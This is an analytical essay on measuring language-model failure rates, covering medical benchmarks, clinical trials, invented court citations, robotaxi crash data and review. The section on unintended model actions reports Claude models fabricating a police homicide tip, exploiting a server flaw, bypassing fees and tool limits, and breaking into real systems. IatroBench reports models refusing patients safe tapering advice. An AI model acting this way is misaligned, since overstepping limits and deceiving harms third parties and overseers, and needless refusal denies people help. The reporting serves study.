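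The study also measured models' confidence on questions of this type, which the research on predictability has mostly not done. The researchers put each question to a model 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. The best models were overconfident, and smaller ones were worse, so asking again would often have produced the same wrong answer. The researchers scored confidence with a measure that mixes calibration and discrimination, so it is unclear whether a stricter confidence threshold would have caught the errors.

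*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran the same questions on 61 later, mostly open models, which averaged 37% on them and 78% on MedQA. Many of those models were small, so the average is weak evidence about how well the best ones perform. Kim and colleagues themselves write that doctors are unlikely to meet such cases in practice, so the failure rate in a clinic can't be inferred from a 50% score on them.

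*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to more ordinary illnesses, using 5,383 paired tests covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the symptoms that distinguish the original disease from a rival, so that the rival becomes the right diagnosis. In pairs where the model diagnosed the first case correctly, GPT-5 gave the same diagnosis for the second case 52% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43%.

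GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. In the altered versions of those cases, it switched to the correct new diagnosis 29% of the time and to some third disease 19% of the time. The researchers kept a pair of cases only if two of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease. At least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro must therefore have accepted each new diagnosis when shown it, although both often failed to produce it unprompted. This suggests that GPT-5's errors were not simply failures to recognise the new disease, and such unused knowledge is one sign of a principled failure.

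The percentages deserve less trust. The cases come from a collection of simulated patients, and the researchers chose those in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. Four physicians approved 96% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but no physicians took the test. Doctors might also find it hard to diagnose a near tie from a short written story, so it is unclear how much of the 52% is due to a weakness specific to language models.

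### Scoring a whole plan of care

A multiple-choice question tests one decision, whereas a doctor's plan contains many. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scores whole plans. Its benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, drawn from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. The researchers changed details that could have identified the patients, but the cases keep much of the uncertainty and clutter of real requests, which exam writers usually edit out.

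Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a particular test or starting a drug at a given dose. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action on a scale from 1 to 9, making 12,747 ratings in all. The ratings determine what counts as an error:

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
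|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 or 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out: severe, moderate or mild |
| 6, 5 or 4 | Experts are unsure | Nothing |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it: mild, moderate or severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. A program built from language models compares each plan with the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

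Wu and colleagues report results for 20 general language models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature before they answer. Depending on the system, they made at least one error with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. For comparison, the researchers also scored recommending nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

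That 37% is also the share of cases that contained a step that was dangerous to omit. If omissions made up about four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors, as they did across all systems, it would have left out such a step in about 20% of all cases, or more than half of the cases that had one.

The benchmark also includes 1,000 variants, ten of each case, with changes that specialists judged irrelevant to the right advice, such as an extra item in the patient's medical history. Every system scored lower on the variants, though the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. Akimitsu found the same weakness in economics problems. This weakness matters more in a clinic, because medical records are full of details irrelevant to the question.

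NOHARM has only 100 separate cases, and their variants do not make it a test on 1,100 independent ones. It can distinguish a system at 3% from one at 25%, but by the rule of three, 100 cases are too few to establish the much lower rates that a hospital might want.

### Why an omission is not a bizarre blunder

More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission, where the harm would come from leaving out something necessary. The rest were errors of commission, where the system recommended something harmful. The case against deployment is mostly about strange errors of commission, such as recommending a blood pressure cuff for the forehead, which are a different kind of problem from a missing blood test.

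Doctors also forget tests and follow-up appointments, and hospitals already use checklists and second opinions to guard against such omissions. A supervisor who knows that a model tends to leave things out knows what to look for, which weakens the premise that nobody can guard against the failures. An omission also usually leaves the patient no worse off than no advice would, provided that the advice does not replace better help.

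In another respect, omissions are more dangerous because they are harder to see. A doctor who reads about a forehead cuff will probably stop, but a sensible plan with one step missing looks like a complete plan. Wu and colleagues warn that this is worse when a system is generally accurate, because people come to trust it. A dose limit on an infusion pump doesn't help if nobody ordered a kidney test. To catch omissions, a checker needs an independent standard for what the plan should contain.

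Errors of commission in NOHARM could look reasonable too. One patient with advanced skin cancer had turned blue and had unstable blood pressure in a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion, but she wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting her cancer specialist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the dose more slowly, with protective drugs. That advice is dangerous, but a person might make the same misjudgement.

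NOHARM doesn't sort errors by cause, so it can't show how many involved common sense. A model might leave out a test because it lacks specialist knowledge, because it missed an unstated fact about the patient, or because it kept the answer short. Brevity explains at least part of the problem, since the general models improved when the researchers asked for complete plans. The clinical tools got worse, perhaps because their makers had already tuned their instructions. The scoring is also strict about anything a plan implies but doesn't state, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors would take for granted.

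A second model can repair some omissions. Wu and colleagues had models review one another's plans and found that a reviewer from a different company improved the score by 2.6 percentage points more than a model reviewing its own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. This is more encouraging than the results on voting among models, plausibly because a reviewer can add a missing step that only one of the models thought of, while a vote can only choose among existing answers.

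Some omissions come from caution rather than ignorance. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote 60 scenarios in which the medically right answer conflicts with what safety training probably encourages, and collected 3,600 responses from six models. In one scenario, a patient has ten days of a sedative left, can't find a doctor to renew it, and asks how to reduce the dose, since stopping suddenly can cause seizures. In all five graded responses, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule, though it explained the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave a schedule every time. Across five models and 22 such pairs of patient and doctor questions, omission scores on a scale from 0 to 4 were 0.38 higher for patients when Claude Opus graded the responses, and 0.22 higher when an independent model did. For steps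 that conflict with safety training, patients received the right advice 13 percentage points less often than doctors, while other steps showed no clear difference. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gringras built the scenarios to produce this conflict, the paired questions differed in more than who was asking, and the two graders disagreed widely about what counted as an omission. But when a model gives a doctor advice that it withholds from a patient, the cause is a policy that developers can change, not a lack of common sense.

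### Doctors working with a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of whether a model helps doctors with the NOHARM cases. They recruited 101 US generalist physicians, most of them in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources such as web searches and reference works, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. Because each physician worked under all three conditions (a crossover design), differences in skill between them largely cancel out. The study produced 606 plans.

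The researchers scored the plans on two qualities. Precision, P, is the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall, R, is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. The combined score is

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

A plan with 90% precision and 50% recall scores 64%, so an accurate but incomplete plan does poorly. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones.

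Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, whether through the chat window or through tools of their choice. The improvement was modest, partly because some physicians with access never used it. Those who did use it scored higher, but that comparison is not randomised, and physicians who chose to use AI may already have been more careful.

Even with help from GPT-5.4, the physicians scored below many of the AI systems working alone. Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that the physicians often left appropriate steps suggested by GPT-5.4 out of their plans. They sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and those who sent more did no better. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all of the model's suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the model.

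This complicates the claim by Emanuel and colleagues in JAMA that having a human stand by to correct an AI is likely to make the results worse. The physicians did not use the model's advice as well as they could have. But the combined plans could beat the model's only because the physicians had thought of appropriate steps that the model's plans lacked, and a clinic that removed the physicians would lose those steps. However, GPT-5.4's score is based on what it wrote in these short chats, and it might have written a fuller plan if asked for one directly. So the calculation does not establish that doctors and a model together would beat the best systems alone.

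The scoring may also favour the models. A physician typing a plan for a study may leave out advice they would give a patient automatically, such as when to come back, and the strict grading counts this as an omission. Language models can write out such advice quickly. The researchers gave physicians and models nearly identical instructions to be complete, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it, because physicians still need more time to type a full answer.

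### Members of the public working with a model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people who, unlike doctors, mostly can't recognise good medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about everyday health problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Each participant was randomly assigned to use one of three models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Each group gave 600 responses.

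Before looking at the participants' results, it helps to know what the models could do. The first two columns of the table show how well they did when the researchers gave them the full scenario. The third shows how often they mentioned a relevant condition while talking to a participant:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Chose the right action, alone | Mentioned a relevant condition to a participant |
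|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

After these conversations, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

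Most of the models' apparent skill was lost in two stages. The first came before the models gave any advice, because participants often left out important facts. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and the participant supplied more later in just seven of those. Doctors expect this and ask questions, since patients can't know which of their symptoms matter. The second came after the models gave advice, because participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right conditions from those suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third were right.

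The models also made errors. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. One model gave someone in Britain a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. These errors are much closer to the unpredictable failures that critics fear than the omissions in NOHARM are, and the people who received them had no training to catch them.

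Ordinary testing would not have predicted the result. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 61% of cases, far more often than real people, and their scores on a scenario were of little or no use in predicting how real people would do on it. Testing only with simulated patients would have missed the main problem in this study, though developers may be tempted to rely on them because they are cheap.

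The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models reasoned at length before answering. Newer models may ask better questions. Afrasyab's study offers some evidence on this, since it also tested how 2026 models handle missing information. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the models noticed the gap or answered as if nothing were missing. When models from other companies judged the responses, Claude Opus 4.8 answered too confidently in 8% of conversations, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%.

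Those rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5's rate was only 14% when it judged itself. On a sample of 50 replies, the four judge models approved between 66% and 84%, whereas two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the true rates may be higher than the models' verdicts suggest. However, Afrasyab's cuts were crude. Of the 33 different messages in that sample, 14 could still be answered after the cut, so a confident reply to them was not necessarily a mistake. The cuts also often fell in the middle of a word, an obvious sign of missing text that a real patient who forgets to mention a symptom would not leave.

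### Potential harm, actual harm and the choice of comparator

Physicians who rate an omission as severe are judging what could happen if someone followed the plan exactly and did nothing more. Whether harm occurs depends on the rest of the system. A nurse may order the missing test, the patient may come back when the symptoms get worse, or an inappropriate drug may do no damage. Errors can also do more harm in practice than the ratings suggest, for instance if a confident plan persuades a doctor not to consult a specialist. Wu and colleagues say that their figures are not rates of real clinical events. Sumant Ranji, one of the NOHARM researchers, objected to the JAMA essay on the grounds that doing better on measurable steps does not always mean better care. His objection also applies to the NOHARM benchmark.

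The cases are also unusual, because primary care doctors wrote to specialists about these patients when they were unsure what to do, and the researchers then chose requests with enough detail and clinical significance. A model could fail much less often in ordinary general practice appointments, or more often in a hospital ward, where patients are sicker and their condition changes by the hour.

Wu and colleagues defend the use of AI advice by asking "compared with what?", and point out that every model they evaluated carried less potential for harm than doing nothing. This matters where people can't get specialist advice, but it is a weak standard for these patients, who already had a doctor and were about to hear from a specialist. Suppose a system's plans have the potential for severe harm in 10% of cases. For patients who would otherwise get no advice, the rate is 37%, so the system would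 be a great improvement. If the alternative is a specialist who replies the next day and makes such errors in 3% of cases, the same system would more than triple the risk. If the specialist takes three months to reply, whether the system is the safer choice depends on how much harm the wait does, which none of these ratings measure.

NOHARM can't measure how well specialists perform, because its answer key consists of specialists' opinions. A model that correctly disagreed with them would lose marks. Showing that a model is better than specialists would require a standard that doesn't depend on their judgement, such as whether patients recovered.

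Bean and colleagues compared three chatbots with what people would have done anyway, which is the most practical comparator. The chatbots looked ready to advise the public when judged by the exam's pass mark, but people who used them did no better than similar people who used a search engine.

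## Records of systems in use

Records of use describe what happened to real people, so unlike NOHARM, they can show whether a potentially harmful error caused harm.

Most of these records omit how often people used the system without trouble, so they give a count of failures but no failure rate. They are also incomplete, because a failure is recorded only if somebody notices it, realises that a model was involved and reports it. Few have a control group of similar people who did not use the model, so it is hard to tell whether people would have done better without it.

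### A checker in Kenyan clinics

The best records come from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads an officer's notes during the visit. The tool runs each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes every decision.

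The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, where some of the 106 clinicians had the tool and the others did not. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the notes:

| Kind of error | Reduction with the tool | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that, without the tool, about a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. The case for measuring rests on the premise that the people who now do crucial tasks make mistakes, and in these clinics they made them often.

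Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write more can reduce errors in the notes without changing how patients fare. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

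In a later randomised trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others.

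In the raw figures, treatment failed slightly less often without the tool, but the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. The notes were again clearly better with the tool. For example, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high.

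The trial found better notes but no detectable benefit to patients, which is consistent with Sumant Ranji's view that measurable steps can improve without care getting better. The trial may also have been too small to detect a benefit, since only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure under either arrangement.

The trial also measured how often the model's own advice was wrong, which field records rarely show. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 as plainly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232, and the experts considered the officer's decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716. At least in these cases, officers mishandled the advice much more often than the model gave bad advice. Similarly,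 Wu and colleagues saw physicians leave GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

Experts found unsafe or inappropriate advice in 4.2% of AI Consult's red alerts. That isn't its overall failure rate, because AI Consult also fails when it shows a green tick beside a mistake, and a review of red alerts can't find those errors. The experts also didn't sort the bad alerts by cause, so nobody knows how many came from a lack of common sense.

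Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. By the rule of three, the absence of attributable serious harm among about 4,700 patients rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,600. This bound is optimistic because patients who share an officer are not independent tests. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, for whom a mistake could do the most damage. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

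### Two single cases

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and the child would have gone home, and she credits the AI tool that checks her work. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started the child on medication.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case on the other side. A 60-year-old man arrived at an American emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became more paranoid, began to see and hear things that weren't there, and tried to leave, so the doctors held him involuntarily. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7.

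Once he had improved, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. He used it for three months and then spent three weeks in hospital. Bromide was once a common sedative, and doctors have long known that it can cause psychosis as it builds up in the body.

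The case shows that someone can come to serious harm after a conversation with a chatbot, and it gives doctors a reason to ask patients where their health advice came from. It doesn't show how often this happens. Nor does it establish what the chatbot wrote, because the doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

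Whether this was a failure of common sense depends on what the man asked in the missing conversation. If he asked what to put on his food instead of salt, the question had an unstated constraint much like the one in the car wash question, because the substitute had to be safe to eat. If he asked only which chemicals can replace chloride, bromide is a reasonable answer, and the model's mistake was at most not asking a clarifying question.

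Njeri's case has the same limits. She may be right that she would have missed the infant's heart defect, but nobody observed what she would have done without AI Consult. Someone who counts the bromide case as evidence against chatbots should also count Njeri's case as evidence for AI Consult, but neither case can replace the trial.

### Invented court citations

Court decisions provide a much longer record. Damien Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions about material that AI invented, most often citations of cases that do not exist. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to the database, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions that ChatGPT had produced. When the court challenged them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.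 In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The database has grown quickly since the first two totals below, which come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest total comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
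| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

New cases may have started to slow. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, but part of it could be due to delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, but the database gained 1,644 cases between mid-December and late November. Roughly 250 of the additions therefore seem to concern earlier decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters may also rise as he finds more.

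None of these numbers is a failure rate, because nobody has counted how many documents people file with AI help. If they filed 100,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, then 1,390 cases would be about 1.4% of them. If they filed ten million, it would be about 0.014%. The number is probably large, since *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites an industry report that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work. Charlotin doubts that there are "that many cases, all things considered". He may be right, but the database isn't enough to confirm it. The count of cases is also incomplete, because the database includes a case only when a court notices the invented material and addresses it in a decision.

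People also contribute to these failures. Hicks reports that more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers and most of the rest involve people who represent themselves. A lawyer who looked up each citation would have caught the error before the judge did. The court record therefore measures how often models invent cases and users fail to check them, so more careful checking could lower the count without any change in the models.

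The name and number of a court case are arbitrary facts of the kind that Kalai and Vempala's proof concerns, so inventing a citation is not a commonsense error. Invented citations are also easy to catch before they reach a judge, even if the tendency to invent them is inherent in language models. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, offers developers a program that compares the citations in a document with more than 18 million real ones and flags any it cannot find.

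Other legal errors have no such check. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. A citation service can catch decisions that have been set aside, but a needless concession looks like ordinary legal writing, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to spot it. Such a concession is arguably closer to a lack of common sense than an invented citation, since people without legal training can see that an advocate shouldn't give things away for nothing. Judges rarely notice such errors, so they could become more common even if the count of invented citations fell to zero.

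### A false tip that nobody noticed

An agent acts without waiting for anyone to read its answer, so its errors can stay hidden longer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of action that the company had not intended. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

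Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", but the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

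The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then discovered that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter, which was not put there to guard against language models, prevented any harm to the investigation.

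This looks like a failure of common sense. Most adults would see, without being told, that a murder tip form is for people who know something about the murder, and that a made-up sighting could mislead detectives. Anthropic's instructions left the model to work this out. But the model may have recognised what the form was for and completed its task regardless. The tip alone doesn't show which happened, and the repair depends on the answer. The model needs to notice more if it overlooked the form's purpose, and needs different priorities if it disregarded it.

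Most of the other actions fit the second explanation better. Anthropic attributes them to "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model that gets around a fee has usually detected the fee, so the problem is a lack of restraint. More common sense might only make the model better at getting around obstacles.

In an earlier report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic found both kinds of fault in more serious incidents. On four occasions, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The company identified "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and "biased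 reasoning", in which the models disregarded or misread evidence that the systems were real. Biased reasoning partly resembles the car wash error, because in both a model gives one part of the prompt more weight than a fact that should have been decisive.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents, which took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further case of similar severity. Most of the 481 million runs gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so four divided by 481 million is not a failure rate. The Claude model that did the review may also share some blind spots with the models it was checking.

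Readers cannot calculate an incident rate for the October cases. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts it had reviewed. Anthropic has complete logs of its own tests, so it is better placed than a court or a hospital to publish a rate. It has suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

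### Robotaxis and logged miles

The record of self-driving taxis, which are not language models, shows how failure rates can be measured when total use is known. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 92% lower for crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% lower for crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. Because serious crashes are rare, the plausible range for the second figure was about 40% to 99%. The 56.7 million miles are also only about a fifth of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock required for a claim about fatalities.

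The researchers worked for Waymo, but outsiders can check the crash counts because American rules require the company to report its crashes to the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but it doesn't show that the taxis drive better than an alert, sober person.

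Some of Waymo's failures have still been odd. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an unusual angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo later recalled the software. Two human drivers would be unlikely to make the same odd mistake so close together, but both cars were running the same program.

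Another recall, in December 2025, covered more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles that might drive past a stopped school bus while children were getting on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations by late November, at least five of them after a software update meant to prevent them, and it reported more in the following weeks. The failure may be principled, but a few months is too short a time to distinguish a principled failure from one that takes several attempts to repair.

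Despite the recalls, the taxis have lower crash rates than human drivers, which is good evidence that strange failures are a poor guide to total harm. But an average over all miles doesn't show where a system does badly. Encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of those miles, so the cars could handle them worse than people do and still have an excellent overall record. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars passed or waited for correctly, so there is no failure rate for these encounters.

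The comparison with language models fails in three respects. Driving is a narrow task, while the same chatbot may write a poem for one person and advise another on a drug dose. Cars log every mile, but a conversation is not a comparable unit of exposure, because most conversations put nobody at risk. Crashes are also hard to overlook, whereas the harm from bad advice may appear months later, to a doctor who doesn't know a chatbot was involved. The Penda trial came closest to overcoming these problems, because the clinics recorded every visit and the researchers followed up the patients. This was possible because the tool was used for one job in one network of clinics.

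### How much of the harm comes from missing common sense

In the available records, commonsense errors account for little of the harm from language models. Invented citations, which are errors about arbitrary facts, make up by far the largest collection of cases with real consequences. Most of the agents' misconduct came from models that continued when they should have stopped. The bromide poisoning, the most serious injury among these cases, may have involved a commonsense error, but nobody can confirm this without the conversation. The false police tip probably did involve one, but the police never acted on the tip.

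This evidence is weaker than it seems, because errors that are easy to recognise are more likely to be recorded. A judge can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A person who walks to the car wash on a chatbot's advice notices the problem, goes home for the car and reports it to no one. In a clinic, if a model failed to account for some plain fact about a patient, the notes would probably show an ordinary missed step, if they showed anything. The records are therefore evidence against the claim that bizarre commonsense errors are already a leading cause of known harm, but they don't put an upper limit on the harm such errors do unnoticed.

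## Deciding whether a failure rate is acceptable

Advising someone to walk to the car wash without their car wastes a minute or two, while the same kind of lapse in a hospital could kill someone. A failure rate counts each as one error, so nobody can tell from the rate alone whether to use a model.

The harm an error does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it, as a bank can when it repays money it took by mistake, but a surgeon can't after removing the wrong kidney. The harm also depends on how soon somebody notices. The man who replaced his table salt with bromide took it for three months, and any pharmacist who heard about it would probably have stopped him. If a model fails or its owner switches it off, someone has to take over, and a clinic that has dismissed its triage nurses has nobody to do so. A failure rate that may rule a model out where a specialist is available may be tolerable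 where patients would otherwise get no advice.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A hospital department handles 10,000 cases a year. Its staff, working without a model and without anyone checking them, make 300 severe errors. A model makes 200, and reviewers check its work before anyone acts on it. The number of errors that reach patients is

cases × failure rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

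| | Severe errors made | Share caught | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 300 | None | 300 |
| Model whose errors look odd | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| Model whose errors look plausible | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| The same model after an update doubles its failure rate | 400 | 20% | 320 |

After the update, the department would do better without the model. But even before the update, one of two models with the same failure rate did four times as much harm as the other. A rival that made only 100 errors, of which reviewers caught 20%, would let 80 through, twice as many as the less accurate model whose errors look odd. Detection can therefore matter more than the average failure rate. The bizarre errors that critics of language models complain about are the safer ones in this department, because reviewers read the output and are more likely to notice them.

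The update makes the model less safe than the staff only because reviewers were already catching few of its errors. If they had caught 80% of the 400 errors, 80 would have reached patients, and the model would still have been much safer than the staff. At the doubled error rate, the model is safer than the staff as long as reviewers catch more than a quarter of its errors.

The comparison is also unfair to the staff, since nobody reviews their work. If the same reviewers checked it and caught 60% of their colleagues' more familiar mistakes, 120 would remain, fewer than the 160 from the model with plausible errors. The totals also don't reflect differences in harm among severe errors. If half of the model's 160 errors caused permanent injuries, compared with a fifth of the unaided staff's 300, the model would cause 80 permanent injuries and the staff 60.

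A real department would have to estimate all these numbers. To reliably distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 3% one, it would need roughly 3,800 cases handled each way, which is about nine months of its work. A model update halfway through would spoil the comparison.

### Human review and automation bias

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. In the 2024 study of difficulty, people who judged models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. Many lawyers have filed invented citations that they could have checked in a minute.

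People also trust good advice too little. Clinical officers in the Kenyan trial ignored many valid alerts, and American physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. They need to know which answers to doubt, and models' confidence scores are often a poor guide.

A hospital cannot use the catch rates from these studies in the calculation, because its own reviewers, errors and time pressure will differ. It can measure its own rate by planting known errors among the model's answers, with a safeguard that stops anyone acting on them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate probably lies between 71% and 87%. The estimate will probably be too high, because people can only plant errors they have thought of, and those are likely to be easier to spot than the real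 ones.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires companies to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on the companies that provide the systems neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. Their legal analysis doesn't measure how much awareness helps, but the concern is reasonable. A reviewer with 30 seconds per case will rely on the model however well she understands the bias. Her employer could give her more time, or have her record her own judgement before she sees the model's.

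### Narrow tasks, automatic checks and gradual release

Safety engineers prefer safeguards that don't depend on a tired person's attention. According to VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, standards such as EN 18228 put safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. Warnings about automation bias belong to the last group.

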